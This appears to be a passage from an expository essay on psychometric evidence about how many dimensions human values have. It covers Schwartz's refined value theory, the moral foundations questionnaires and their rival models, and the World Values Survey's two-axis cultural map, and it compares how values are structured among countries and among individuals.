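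Eldad Davidov and his colleagues used European Social Survey data to test the ten values by confirmatory factor analysis (CFA), with each value as a factor and each item tied to only one factor. They found that some neighbouring values had estimated correlations close to 1 or above it.

Unlike a correlation between two sets of answers, an estimated correlation between two factors can exceed 1. If all items have the same loading, the estimate is the average correlation between items for different values, divided by the average correlation between items for the same value. If these averages are 0.33 and 0.30, the estimate is 1.1. An estimate above 1 therefore means that items for neighbouring values correlate more strongly with each other than items for the same value do.

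Beierlein, Davidov and colleagues (2012) report in *Testing the discriminant validity of Schwartz' Portrait Value Questionnaire items* that three pairs of values were hard to distinguish: universalism and benevolence, conformity and tradition, and power and achievement. Davidov's team merged each pair, which left seven values. This gives researchers a model they can estimate, but they can no longer test whether, for example, power and achievement affect voting differently.

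Knoppen and Saris attribute this to the items instead. One of the three portraits meant to measure power describes a man who wants to be rich and own expensive things, while the other two describe men who like to give orders and make decisions. Wealth can be a source of power, but it can also be a mark of success, which belongs to achievement. Because Schwartz had chosen items for breadth, many values included items that also fit another value, and each such item raised the correlation between the two factors.

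They tested the 40 portraits on two samples of German students, with 395 and 321 people. In the first sample, a model with ten values fitted badly, with a comparative fit index (CFI) of 0.83, and their software flagged 78 places where the model might be wrong. They then examined the values separately and in neighbouring pairs, and proposed 15 narrower values. Schwartz co-authored the version published in 2013, and so endorsed the view that his own choice of items was at fault.

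Beierlein and colleagues repeated the analysis on a representative sample of 1,966 Germans and mostly agreed. The portrait of the man who wants to be rich did have a substantial loading on achievement. But they could not reproduce the split of conformity into two parts when they analysed its four items alone. Concern for society also correlated about as strongly with benevolence (0.69) as with concern for nature (0.70), the other part of universalism, so on these figures a researcher could just as well group it with either.

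In a second study, Beierlein and colleagues used 33 newer items and separated 11 values without merging any. This favours Knoppen and Saris, because the disputed values could be told apart with better items. But to get 11 distinct factors, Beierlein and colleagues kept only one part of each value. A questionnaire with items from the middle of each region, and none from the borders, will make a continuum look like a set of separate values.

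*The number of distinct basic values and their structure assessed by PVQ-40* (2012) used the 40 portraits with 10,439 people in Poland and found 15 values. Knoppen and Saris also list 15, but they divide the circle differently. They split conformity into self-restraint and following norms, and include only societal security. The Polish study keeps conformity whole and splits security into national and personal.

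### Nineteen values from the same circle

In a 2012 paper, Schwartz and colleagues introduced a questionnaire to measure 19 values. To choose them, they identified separate parts in the definition of each of the ten values, then looked for signs of those parts in 344 maps from 83 countries and in four earlier CFA studies. They divided universalism into concern for all people, protection of nature, and tolerance, self-direction into freedom of thought and freedom of action, and power into dominance over people and control of resources. They also divided security into personal and societal security, conformity into obeying rules and not upsetting others, and benevolence into caring and dependability.

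Stimulation, hedonism and achievement remained single values. Humility, which earlier questionnaires had measured as part of tradition, became a separate value. So did "face", the wish to protect one's public image and avoid humiliation, which fills a gap on the map between power and security.

These choices required judgment as well as data. Both lists of 15 values divide achievement, but Schwartz and colleagues kept it whole because the two factors in earlier studies correlated highly and matched no distinction in the theory. They also concluded that health is probably a separate value, but its position was unstable. In 45% of 255 samples, the health item lay far from the other security items. They did not add health to the 19 values, and none of the 57 items in the new questionnaire mentions it. Few people would call health unimportant, so a value can be missing from the count for reasons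 unrelated to how much people care about it.

In 2010 the team gave the questionnaire to 6,059 people in 15 samples from 10 countries, including Finland, Israel, New Zealand, Turkey and the United States. Nearly two thirds were university students. Each value had three new items, each a single sentence. The team ran a CFA with 19 factors, plus one for a general tendency to give high or low ratings. In the larger set of samples its CFI was 0.87, so the team removed nine items and moved another to a different value. The CFI then rose to 0.92, above the team's own minimum of 0.90 but below the traditional 0.95. In the other set, which used an 11-point answer scale and had many missing answers, it reached 0.89.

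One of the nine discarded items describes a man who wants people to treat him "with respect and dignity". Respondents had rated it higher than both items about face that the researchers kept. The researchers discarded it because it did not fit the statistical model, but an item's fit does not depend on how many people would refuse to live without what it describes.

The maps also supported the 19 values, though the test was lenient. Schwartz and colleagues counted a value with three items as distinct if they could draw a border around its items, bending it as needed, without enclosing more than one item from another value. The average sample had 17.8 distinct values under this rule and a similar one for values with two items. In the combined map of nine countries, humility shared a region with not upsetting others. Benevolence and universalism had swapped places in all 15 samples, as they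 had in the Polish study, and the researchers say they have no definitive explanation.

Schwartz and his colleagues could also combine neighbouring regions of the circle to recover the earlier sets of ten and four values from the same answers. All ten original values appeared in 13 of the 15 samples, and the four higher-order values appeared in all 15. They describe dividing the circle into 19, ten, four or two parts as equally legitimate, and advise researchers to choose the number that suits their purpose.

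In *A Hierarchical Structure of Basic Human Values*, Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2014) tested three of these levels in one model, using 3,261 of the same respondents. The model groups the 19 values into the broader ones, and those into the four higher-order values. The CFI was 0.88, again below their limit of 0.90, but they accepted the model because it was complex and its other fit index was acceptable. They had to let achievement load on openness to change and conformity load on self-transcendence. They point out that a circle of values should produce such links, because a value near a border belongs partly to both sides.

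The results also show that two axes do not capture everything about the 19 values. If they did, the correlation between two values, corrected for measurement error, would equal the cosine of the angle between them. Nineteen values can't all be more than 19 degrees apart on a circle, so at least one pair would have a correlation of about 0.95 or higher. Schwartz and colleagues used CFA, which corrects for measurement error, and found that none of the 171 correlations between the 19 factors exceeded 0.80.

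The participation ratio gives a rough idea of how many directions there are. In the larger set of samples, the correlations between the factors had a mean of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.23, so the average squared correlation was 0.18² + 0.23², or about 0.085. The effective dimension is then

19 / (1 + 18 × 0.085) ≈ 7.5.

The same calculation gives about 6.5 for the other set, whereas nineteen values spread evenly around a perfect circle would give exactly 2. The axes describe how the values are arranged, but they leave out much of how people's values differ.

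### What the finer distinctions predict

The wording of the questionnaire could still explain why there are nineteen factors. The three portraits for the protection of nature describe someone who cares for nature, someone who works against threats to nature and someone who wants to protect the natural environment. Almost any topic would get its own factor if a questionnaire had three items about it in slightly different words. A narrow value is more convincing as a separate value if it also predicts something that its neighbours don't.

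Security is the clearest example. Vecchione and his colleagues measured societal and personal security separately and asked people in Italy, Spain and Germany about the consequences of immigration. Schwartz and colleagues report that in all three countries, people who put more weight on societal security were much more likely to see immigration as harmful, while the weight they put on personal security did not predict their view. These results suggest that worries about the stability of society explain the link between security and views on immigration. A researcher with a single security score would still have found the link, but could easily have attributed it to fear of crime.

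Merging values can also hide effects that run in opposite directions. In an Italian sample from 2010, older people cared more than younger people about nature (a correlation with age of 0.26) and about equality and justice (0.17), but less about tolerance (−0.13). An earlier Italian study that measured universalism as a whole found a correlation with age of only 0.09, which on its own would suggest that age made little difference.

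Schwartz and colleagues also compared how well the 10 and 19 values predicted two opinions across all their samples. The values that mattered among the original ten explained 14.3% of the variance in whether people thought it was hard to get ahead without a lot of money, while the narrower values explained 16.5%. For whether same-sex couples should have the same rights as married couples, the figures were 13.0% and 15.3%, with gender included in both models. The gain is about two percentage points each time, and roughly 84% of the variance remains unexplained. The narrower values are more useful for showing which part of a broad value is responsible. For the first opinion, it was the desire for wealth, not the desire to dominate others.

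The researchers also found that each value's correlations with at least two of 22 other variables, such as religious practice, age and attitudes to war, differed significantly from those of its neighbours on the circle. For example, societal security had a correlation of 0.21 with the view that war is sometimes the only solution to international problems, while personal security had one of 0.03. The differences they report went in the predicted direction in at least 13 samples where they had asked the question, so chance is not a good explanation for them, even though some significant differences are easy to find with 22 variables and more than 3,600 respondents.

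### Tests in 49 groups and in China

Most respondents in the 2012 study were well educated and lived in fairly rich countries. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, therefore tested a revised version of the questionnaire on 53,472 people, in 32 languages versions. They report that the combined map reproduced the theorised order of all 19 values perfectly, and that their models distinguished almost all the values in every group. The questionnaire measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups and two more in most groups, but it failed to measure the other two reliably in most groups.

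Humility appears to be one of the harder values to measure. It had the lowest reliability in the 2012 study, where only about 40% of the variation in its scores reflected the value itself, compared with 76% for the protection of nature. It was also the least reliable of the 19 values in *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*. The 2026 scoping review found that the portrait questionnaires had the best evidence of reliability among the instruments for Schwartz's values. It also describes the 19 values as "non-discrete".

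To compare groups, researchers need reliability within each group and also measurement invariance, which means that the questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in every group. Schwartz and Cieciuch found that almost all values met the standard for comparing correlations across groups. Comparing average importance requires a stricter standard. In *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*, Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2014) report that across eight countries, only 10 of the 19 values met this stricter standard exactly, though all 19 met a more lenient version that allows small differences between countries.

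Results from China have been mixed. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a reanalysis in which five of six Chinese samples fitted the circle rather poorly. It then describes a study of 10,652 students in which the circle with ten values did appear. In another study, of 2,569 people, achievement correlated more with some distant values than with its neighbours on the circle, but that study used only the correlations and included no map.

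Wang and colleagues surveyed 9,590 people in 2023 and 2024. Their map broadly matched the theorised circle, but some of the 19 values were in different positions, which they attribute to Chinese culture. They measured reliability by Cronbach's alpha, which rises with the number of items and the average correlation between them. Alpha was 0.81 for the protection of nature but only 0.47 for humility, 0.54 for face and 0.55 for dependability. Each value had three items, so the average correlation was about 0.23 between the humility items and 0.59 between the nature items.

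For the four higher-order values, alpha was between 0.83 and 0.90, partly because each combines the items of several values. Alpha rises with the number of items even if the correlations between them stay the same. Researchers who want reliable scores from a short survey therefore have a practical reason to report four values, even if their respondents distinguish many more. Wang and colleagues also tested each of the four in a separate CFA, and the fit was mostly acceptable. More than half of their respondents were under 18, so these results apply more to Chinese school pupils than to the country's adults.

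## The moral foundations questionnaires

Schwartz's questionnaires cover goals of every kind, including wealth and excitement. Moral foundations theory covers only the concerns that lead people to call something right or wrong. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed it in 2004. They argued that evolution prepared people for several distinct kinds of moral reaction, and that each culture builds its own morality on them. Researchers analyzing questionnaire answers have since found two, three, five, six or seven kinds. One team found two and another found seven using data collected for the same study.

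### Five foundations in two groups

Haidt and Joseph drew on evolutionary psychology, cultural psychology and anthropology, and settled on five candidates: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Cultures can attach very different rules to the same foundation. Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, give the example of Brahmins in India who think it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death, because they associate death with pollution. In the theory's terms this is a rule about purity, although people in Western countries see nothing wrong with either act. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, the kind of society that most psychological research has studied.)

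In 2013 Haidt's group listed five criteria for calling something a foundation. People must commonly use it to judge others' behaviour, and it must trigger quick emotional reactions. It must also be widespread across cultures, show signs of being innate, and fit an existing evolutionary explanation. None of these criteria requires a foundation to appear as a separate factor in a survey. The group also never insisted that there are exactly five foundations, and has discussed liberty as another candidate. Its main claim is pluralism, the view that morality is more than one thing.

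The theory divides the five foundations into two sets. Care and fairness are "individualizing" foundations because they protect individuals from harm and unfair treatment. Loyalty, authority and purity are "binding" foundations because they hold groups together. In the United States, progressives score slightly higher than conservatives on the individualizing foundations, and conservatives score higher on the binding ones.

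### The first questionnaire

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which Graham and colleagues published in 2011, has six items for each foundation, three in each of two formats. In the fifteen "relevance" items, respondents rate how much a consideration matters when they decide whether something is right or wrong. In the fifteen "judgment" items, they rate how far they agree with a moral statement.

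| Foundation | Example item | Format |
|---|---|---|
| Care | "Whether or not someone was cruel" | Relevance |
| Fairness | "Whether or not some people were treated differently from others" | Relevance |
| Loyalty | "I am proud of my country's history" | Judgment |
| Authority | "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn" | Judgment |
| Purity | "People should not do things that are disgusting, even if no one is harmed" | Judgment |

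Graham and colleagues collected answers online from 34,476 people, mostly in Western countries. They compared models with one to six factors, and another that grouped the five foundations under two broader factors. The model with five correlated factors fitted best. *Remapping the foundations of morality* (Zakharin and Bates, 2021) reports that this model's root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) was 0.046, which is within the usual limit of 0.06. But its comparative fit index (CFI) was only 0.82, far below the usual minimum of 0.95, so the model still left out much of the pattern in the answers.

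The two indices can disagree like this when items correlate weakly, because the baseline model used for the CFI then fits less badly, so there is less room to improve on it. The items for some foundations do correlate weakly. When Atari and colleagues gave the questionnaire to 840 people in the United States and India, Cronbach's alpha was 0.64 for fairness and 0.86 for purity. With six items per foundation, those values correspond to average correlations between items of about 0.23 for fairness and 0.51 for purity.

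Other researchers repeated the analysis elsewhere. The five-factor model had a CFI of 0.83 in a national sample of 3,994 New Zealanders, 0.75 in a representative Finnish sample, and 0.68 among students in Sweden, Hungary and South Korea. In most of these studies it still did better than the alternatives, though it never fitted well. The model fitted much better when researchers used only the 15 relevance items. In data from a large international replication project, the CFI was then 0.94 in both Western and non-Western countries. Having half as many items and only one format probably both helped.

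### Two, three or seven

Some researchers concluded that five factors were too many. Smith and colleagues reported that the items did not reliably form five factors in their samples but fell into two, and that the structure differed between the United States and Australia. In two British samples totaling 750 people, Harper and Rhodes found that the original items reflected "compassion" and "traditionalism", which roughly match the theory's two groups. When they added nine items about liberty, a model with liberty as a third factor described the answers better than one with liberty as a sixth foundation. The drop from five factors to two came from different samples and a different reading of the same items.

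Zakharin and Bates instead changed the model. They developed it on half of a sample of about 2,000 people in Britain and checked it on the other half. They then tested it on four datasets from other researchers, which brought the total to 11,496 people. In one of these datasets, Smith and colleagues had surveyed 1,052 Americans.

Zakharin and Bates first added one factor for each item format. Some people rate almost every consideration as relevant, so answers to relevance items about cruelty and disgust will correlate even if people don't connect the two topics. A model with only foundations can't account for this. Zakharin and Bates then added a binding factor and an individualizing factor that loaded directly on the items. Earlier researchers had placed these two factors above the foundations, which had not improved the fit.

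Some items still correlated more than the model implied, so Zakharin and Bates increased the number of foundations to seven. They split purity into the avoidance of disgusting or unnatural things and "sanctity", which covers chastity, God's approval and the different roles of men and women. They also split loyalty to one's country from loyalty to "clan", meaning family and community. The other three foundations are care, fairness and a narrower authority factor. Finally, they added two general factors that affect all items. The table gives the CFI after each step in three of the datasets.

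| Model | Online, mostly Western (7,130) | United States (1,052) | Chinese students (452) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two factors | 0.750 | 0.746 | 0.585 |
| Five factors | 0.813 | 0.816 | 0.607 |
| Five, plus item formats | 0.877 | 0.875 | 0.794 |
| Plus binding and individualizing | 0.913 | 0.910 | 0.835 |
| Plus two new foundations | 0.931 | 0.929 | 0.871 |
| Plus first general factor | 0.955 | 0.952 | 0.911 |
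| Plus second general factor | 0.971 | 0.964 | 0.932 |

The two extra foundations raised the CFI by only 0.02 to 0.04, while the item formats raised it by 0.06 in the Western samples and by 0.19 in the Chinese one. This comparison is a little unfair to the new foundations, because Zakharin and Bates added them later, when there was less misfit left to remove. Still, most of the improvement over the five-factor model did not come from the two extra foundations. The final model has 13 factors for 30 items and estimates 232 quantities, compared with 100 for the five-factor model. It also fitted new samples well, apart from the Chinese one. This suggests that it describes more than chance patterns in the British data, although each new foundation rests on only three items.

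Using five samples totaling 464,229 people, Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023) confirmed in *Measuring Morality* that the format matters. They kept the original five foundations and modeled each item as depending on both its foundation and its format. This greatly improved the model's fit and changed how strongly the foundations correlated with people's attitudes, ways of thinking and moral decisions. Nobody yet knows whether the format factors reflect anything about morality or only habits of answering.

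### Politics and the general factors

The first of the two general factors separates the political left from the right. In the British sample, it had a loading of 0.35 on the statement that it is wrong for rich children to inherit a lot while poor children inherit nothing, and −0.54 on teaching children respect for authority. The second factor raises all the answers together. It could reflect a real difference in how much people care about morality, or it could be agreement bias. Zakharin and Bates could not tell which, because the questionnaire has no reversed items.

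The political factor is a problem for the claim that these factors come from evolved foundations. If a party tells its supporters what to think about inheritance, the army and sex, their answers on all three will correlate, whatever their moral psychology. Zakharin and Bates cite an experiment in which Ciuk added partisan cues to the items and found that people's answers shifted towards their own side. They also cite research by Smith, Hatemi and colleagues, which found that people's scores changed over time and followed their political attitudes rather than causing them. A meta-analysis by Kivikangas and colleagues found almost no correlation between foundations and political orientation in Black samples.

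Atari and colleagues describe an earlier comparison between the United States and Iran, which also suggests that the grouping into individualizing and binding foundations depends on the society. In the American answers, care and fairness formed one cluster, and loyalty, authority and purity another, with no connection between them. In Iran, all five were more closely linked. The grouping may partly reflect how Americans divide over politics.

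### The revised questionnaire

Atari, Haidt, Graham and three colleagues published a new questionnaire in 2023, after accepting the criticism that "fairness" covered two ideas. Equality is the view that people should be treated equally and end up with equal amounts, and proportionality is the view that people should get what they have earned. A person can want both less inequality and higher pay for harder work, so a low score on one does not imply a high score on the other.

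The team decided on six foundations before collecting any data, then wrote 116 items to measure them. They dropped the relevance format because it had confused researchers and lowered reliability. Respondents now rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 to 5. Over three rounds of testing in the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China, the team cut the list to 50 items. They gave these to 3,902 people in 19 other countries, including Egypt, Japan, Kenya, Peru and Russia, and kept 36 items, six for each foundation. A last study tested the final questionnaire in three populations. Altogether, the studies covered 25 populations.

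The data supported more than one number of factors. In the second round, with 73 items, parallel analysis suggested between five and seven factors depending on the settings, and Atari and colleagues chose six. In the third round, they also drew a network of the correlations among items, and a clustering method put loyalty and authority in the same cluster.

They report a CFI of 0.98 for the final 36 items, but this comes from a model that lets every item load on every factor. For example, the statement that the strength of a sports team comes from the loyalty of its members loaded 0.10 on loyalty and 0.36 on authority. When they restricted each item to its own foundation, the CFI across the 19 countries fell to 0.90. For single countries, it ranged from 0.79 in Argentina to 0.91 in the United Arab Emirates. They then allowed 21 pairs of items within the same foundation to correlate beyond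 what the foundation explained, which raised the single-country average to 0.89. This is clearly better than the old questionnaire achieved in most samples, but still below 0.95.

The evidence for splitting fairness is stronger. Equality and proportionality had an average correlation of 0.21 across the 19 countries, ranging from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. They also predicted different opinions. In the last study, with 1,410 people, Atari and colleagues used all six foundations together to predict support for redistributing wealth. Predicted support was 0.56 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation of equality, but did not vary with proportionality. For the view that rewards should follow merit, the figures were 0.59 for proportionality and −0.29 for equality. The old fairness score mixed the two and correlated only 0.33 with equality and 0.20 with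 proportionality. Across 30 outcomes, the new questionnaire explained an average of 37% of the variance, compared with 30% for the old one.

Five of the six final equality items are about money or resources, and three of those say, with slightly different wording, that everyone should have about the same amount of money. Americans in the second round gave one of these an average of only 2.4 out of 5. The team dropped an item saying that everyone should have equal opportunities in life, which had averages above 4 in the United States, India and Iran. High agreement was not the only reason, since the team had considered the spread of the answers, the wording and the overlap with other items, and also discarded an equality item with lower ratings. Even so, the equality factor now measures something that people disagree about, and the questionnaire no longer includes the item on equal opportunities,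 which most of them accept.

Family loyalty disappeared in a similar way. In the second round, three items about it loaded at 0.35 to 0.42 on the authority factor but only 0.16 to 0.26 on the loyalty factor, which mostly concerned love of one's country. The final questionnaire asks about countries, communities and a sports team, and includes obedience to parents under authority, but it has no item on family loyalty. Few people would take this to mean that family loyalty is morally unimportant.

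### Six factors in other countries

Several teams have since tested the new questionnaire. Frisari, Bonora and colleagues gave it to 947 Italian adults, whom they found by asking participants to recruit others (*Italian adaptation and psychometric analysis of the moral foundations questionnaire 2*, 2025). A confirmatory factor analysis supported the six factors, and the same structure held for women and men. A Turkish study also supported six. In a 2023 follow-up with British and American respondents, Zakharin and Bates again split loyalty, this time into loyalty to a group and loyalty to a nation, which would make seven factors.

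In *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation*, Wild, Fobi and Möhring (2025) reanalysed answers from 1,049 trainee teachers at one university in Ghana. They compared a model with six correlated factors to one that grouped the six under two broader factors, individualizing and binding. The models fitted almost equally well, with CFIs of 0.980 and 0.978. But the two broader factors correlated at 0.97, so the respondents hardly distinguished between them.

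The six factors were not very distinct either. Every foundation loaded above 0.90 on its group except equality, which loaded at 0.41. Multiplying these loadings gives the correlations that the model implies between the foundations. The five foundations other than equality correlate with one another at nearly 0.8 or higher, and equality correlates with them at roughly 0.4. The participation ratio of this correlation matrix is at most about 1.8. A six-factor model can therefore fit very well even though respondents differ in fewer than two effective dimensions.

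The strong correlation in Ghana may come partly from a general tendency to give high or low ratings. Schwartz's team included a factor for that tendency, but the model for Ghana had none. Wild and colleagues also point out that in the moral tradition of the Akan, the largest ethnic group in Ghana, someone becomes a person through others. People raised in that tradition may not separate protecting individuals from holding a community together, even if they care about both. The correlation therefore doesn't show that these Ghanaians have a simpler morality than Schwartz's respondents, whose 19 values had an effective dimension of about seven.

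Purity is the weakest of the six foundations. In Ghana its alpha was 0.58. In the 19-country study it was the only foundation that failed the team's standard for comparing average scores between countries, because people with the same general concern for purity answered some items differently depending on where they lived. Answers differed most on the item about treating the human body like a temple. Wild and colleagues cite a review by the psychologist Kurt Gray and others that sorted the meanings of "purity" into nine groups, so it is not surprising that six questions about chastity, swearing and natural medicines don't measure the same thing everywhere.

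### Morality as seven kinds of cooperation

Oliver Scott Curry and his colleagues agree with moral foundations theory that morality has several parts, but disagree about which ones. In their theory, morality as cooperation, moral rules are solutions to recurring problems of living together. They derive seven kinds of rule from evolutionary biology and game theory: helping one's family, supporting one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly, and respecting others' property. According to Zakharin and Bates, Curry's group object that moral foundations theory merges domains that should be separate, leaves out heroism, and includes purity and care for its own sake, which they think are not really moral.

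Curry's main evidence comes from ethnography rather than factor analysis. He and two colleagues searched ethnographic records from 60 societies for moral judgements of the seven kinds of behaviour, and found that people almost always considered them good. This supports the claim that all seven matter widely, but it does not show whether individuals differ along seven dimensions. To test that, his group developed its own questionnaire. They also tested the original moral foundations questionnaire on 1,042 people in Britain, and rejected it because its CFI was only 0.91 even after they had allowed for the two item formats.

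Zakharin and Bates have since shown that a more complex model of the same questionnaire can fit well, so the poor fit alone does not refute moral foundations theory. Their split between clan and country also resembles Curry's distinction between family and group. In *Mapping Moral Dimensions in Italy*, Frisari, Kosic and Vecchione (2026) found that scores on an Italian version of Curry's questionnaire correlated with scores on the moral foundations questionnaire. The cooperation scores also predicted political orientation and the intention to act immorally, with patterns that varied by type of cooperation.

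The Brahmin rule about cutting one's hair is a harder case for Curry, because it is difficult to say which problem of cooperation it solves. If he treats it as a custom outside morality, he can keep seven kinds of morality, but only because of how he defines "moral". The people who follow the rule would presumably say it is a moral one. Correlations can't settle whether it is, since an analyst has to choose what counts as a moral question before anyone answers it.

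### Harm as the only foundation

Gray and his colleagues go further and argue that all moral judgement rests on a single concern, harm. They say people find an act wrong to the extent that they see someone intentionally harming a vulnerable victim. Purity is the obvious objection, since people condemn sexual or religious offences that seem to hurt nobody. Gray answers that those who condemn such acts do see a victim, such as the offender's soul or children who might copy the offender. *The Myth of Harmless Wrongs in Moral Cognition* (Gray, Schein and Ward, 2014) reports experiments in which people perceived victims even in apparently harmless wrongs.

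Defenders of several foundations can reply that "harm" then becomes so broad that it covers any objection, and that some people object to an act even after being told it is harmless. Atari and colleagues tested an item about being bothered by disgusting behaviour "even if no one is harmed". Average answers were 3.0 out of 5 in the United States, 3.6 in India and 3.3 in Iran. Gray could answer that respondents who agreed did not really believe that nobody was harmed. To find out, researchers would have to ask what harm people see in each act and test whether their condemnation varies with it. Neither moral foundations questionnaire includes such questions.

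The number of factors doesn't settle the question either. If conservatives see harm in promiscuity and progressives see it in inherited wealth, their answers will form at least two factors, even if they all judge by harm alone. Likewise, the very high correlations in Ghana don't prove Gray right, because agreement bias could also produce them.

Gray's single foundation, harm, would still produce a long list of requirements. Someone who wanted to avoid every act that people consider harmful would have to know what they count as harm, which could include damage to a body, a reputation, a friendship, a nation or a soul.

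## The two axes of the World Values Survey

Schwartz and the moral foundations researchers mostly looked for factors among individuals, whereas the political scientist Ronald Inglehart looked for them among countries. He and his colleague Christian Welzel drew a map that places each country by two scores. The World Values Survey Association's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), the announcement of a new edition, claims that despite many nuanced differences, human belief systems "boil down to these two major dimensions ...". The two dimensions summarise national averages on certain questions well, but they fit individuals much less well, and researchers who start from other questions find a different number of dimensions even among countries.

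### Ten questions and two axes

The World Values Survey and the related European Values Study have interviewed representative samples of adults since 1981, in waves several years apart. Their questionnaires contain several hundred items on religion, family, work, politics and sex. Inglehart built the first version of his two dimensions in 1997 from 22 variables from these surveys. In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* (2005), Inglehart and Welzel cut the list to ten, because a country missing data on any one variable drops out of the analysis.

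They averaged each country's answers to each question, so that a country counted as a single respondent with ten answers. They then ran a factor analysis on these averages from more than 200 surveys in 78 societies, kept two factors, and used a varimax rotation. The table gives the loadings next to those from a second analysis of individual people's answers.

| Indicator | Axis | Loading, countries | Loading, individuals |
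|---|---|---|---|
| God is very important in one's life | Traditional | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Children should learn obedience and faith rather than independence and determination | Traditional | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Abortion is never justifiable | Traditional | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Strong national pride | Traditional | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| More respect for authority would be good | Traditional | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Economic and physical security come before self-expression and quality of life | Survival | 0.87 | 0.59 |
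| Not very happy | Survival | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Homosexuality is never justifiable | Survival | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Has not signed a petition and would not | Survival | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| One must be very careful about trusting people | Survival | 0.46 | 0.44 |

The first axis runs from "traditional" to "secular-rational" values, and the second from "survival" to "self-expression". *World Value Survey Data*, a guide to the variables, gives the wording of the questions. Respondents rate the importance of God, and how far abortion and homosexuality can be justified, from 1 to 10. For the question about children, they pick up to five qualities from a list. For the item on security, which is the test that Clarke and colleagues altered, they pick the most important and next most important goals from a list of four, which includes fighting rising prices and protecting free speech.

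Several of these indicators are not values in Schwartz's sense of broad goals that guide a person's life. Happiness is a state of mind, trust is largely a belief about other people, and signing a petition is an action. The map therefore shows how countries differ in outlook and circumstances as well as in values.

Inglehart and Welzel link each axis to a stage of economic history. In their account, industrialization makes societies more secular. When services and knowledge work later come to dominate the economy, more people grow up taking survival for granted, and they care more about self-expression. Poor societies therefore tend to lie in the corner of the map for traditional and survival values, and rich ones in the corner for secular and self-expression values.

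In *Exploring the Unknown*, Inglehart and Welzel tested this account on 64 societies. They predicted each society's position in the surveys of 1999–2001 from its income, the make-up of its workforce, its years under communist rule and its cultural zone, such as Protestant Europe or the Islamic countries. On average, the predicted and actual positions fell within a circle that covers less than 2% of the map. Inglehart and Welzel already had the results, so the predictions were not blind, but earlier waves had not covered twelve of the societies. The positions would hardly be so predictable if the axes reflected only quirks of the questionnaire.

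### What the 71 per cent measures

Across countries, the first factor accounts for 46% of the variance in the ten indicators and the second for 25%. Together they account for 71% of the variance in national averages on ten questions that Inglehart and Welzel selected partly because they were good indicators of the two dimensions. The 71% is therefore not the share of human values that two dimensions capture.

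They started from the variables that had marked the two dimensions in an earlier analysis, and kept those that were asked about in the same way in all four waves. This selection raises the percentage of variance explained, because questions that load strongly on two factors in one wave will usually do so again in the next. With the longer list of more than twenty variables, Inglehart's two dimensions had accounted for just over half of the variance between countries.

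The ten questions are a good substitute for the longer list. Scores from the five questions for each dimension correlate at 0.95 or 0.96 with scores from the eleven that Inglehart had used. Inglehart and Welzel note that they deliberately chose varied topics, although five questions about religion would have produced an even tighter cluster.

They also show that the axes are related to many attitudes beyond the ten questions. They list 24 other variables that go with traditional values, including belief in heaven, disapproval of divorce and the wish to make one's parents proud. The median correlation with the first axis is 0.61, which gives 0.37 when squared. The axis therefore accounts for a little over a third of the national differences on a typical item in the list, even though the list contains only variables that correlate closely with it. A country's position helps predict its average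 view on many subjects, but it leaves most of the variation in those views unexplained.

### The same questions among individuals

When Inglehart and Welzel analyzed individual answers instead of averages, using up to 165,594 people in 65 societies, the same questions formed the same two groups. But the first factor now accounted for 26% of the variance and the second for 13%, leaving 61% of the differences between people unexplained.

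Even the remaining 39% is less impressive than it looks if the percentages refer to principal components, the method Inglehart used in 1997, because any two components of ten unrelated questions would account for 20% of the variance.

On the same assumption, we can estimate the effective dimension from the published percentages. The two largest eigenvalues are 4.6 and 2.5 for countries, and 2.6 and 1.3 for individuals. The other eight are unknown, but none can be larger than the second, and all ten must sum to 10. The participation ratio must therefore be between about 3.0 and 3.5 for countries, and between about 6.2 and 7.6 for individuals. On these ten questions, individuals differ in roughly twice as many effective dimensions as countries do.

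Inglehart and Welzel attribute the weaker loadings among individuals to random measurement error, much of which cancels out when they average a country's answers. That is part of the explanation, but averaging also cancels out real differences between people in the same country.

Suppose a survey asks 1,000 people in each of many countries about national pride and respect for authority. Each answer is the sum of a national part, which everyone in the country shares, and a personal part. The national part makes up 10% of the variance of each answer, and the two national parts correlate at 0.9 across countries. The personal parts are unrelated to each other. The correlation between the two answers across individuals is then

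0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09,

so knowing how proud someone is tells a researcher almost nothing about that person's view of authority.

Now the researcher averages the answers in each country. The national part stays as it was, but the variance of the personal part falls from 0.9 to 0.9/1,000, or 0.0009. The correlation between the averages is

0.09 / (0.1 + 0.0009) ≈ 0.89.

The two questions share less than 1% of their variance among individuals and about 80% among countries. With ten questions of this kind, the largest component would explain 18% of the variance among individuals and 90% among countries. These figures would be the same even if the personal parts consisted entirely of deeply held convictions.

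The two levels can even have different structures. If the personal parts had a correlation of −0.1, the correlation among individuals would be zero, because 0.1 × 0.9 and 0.9 × (−0.1) cancel. The correlation among national averages would still be 0.89. Researchers therefore can't assume that a strong pattern among countries also exists among the people who live there, or dismiss it as a mistake because it is absent among individuals.

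The same survey can produce different numbers of factors for individuals and for countries. The Social Axioms Survey, for example, asks about general beliefs on how the world works, such as whether effort brings rewards. Researchers found five factors among individuals but only two among countries.

The World Values Survey Association's 2023 statement can therefore mean two things. If "belief systems" refers to what individuals believe, evidence from the map's own creators shows that the statement is wrong, because the two factors miss most of the variation among individuals even on the questions that define the factors. If it refers only to how average beliefs differ between countries, the statement is more plausible, though the two factors leave 29% of those differences unexplained even on the ten selected questions.

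### How much countries differ at all

In the example, only a tenth of the variance was between countries. The larger the actual share, the more we could learn about individuals from a map of countries. In a 2010 article, the map's creators argued that differences between countries are much larger than differences within them.

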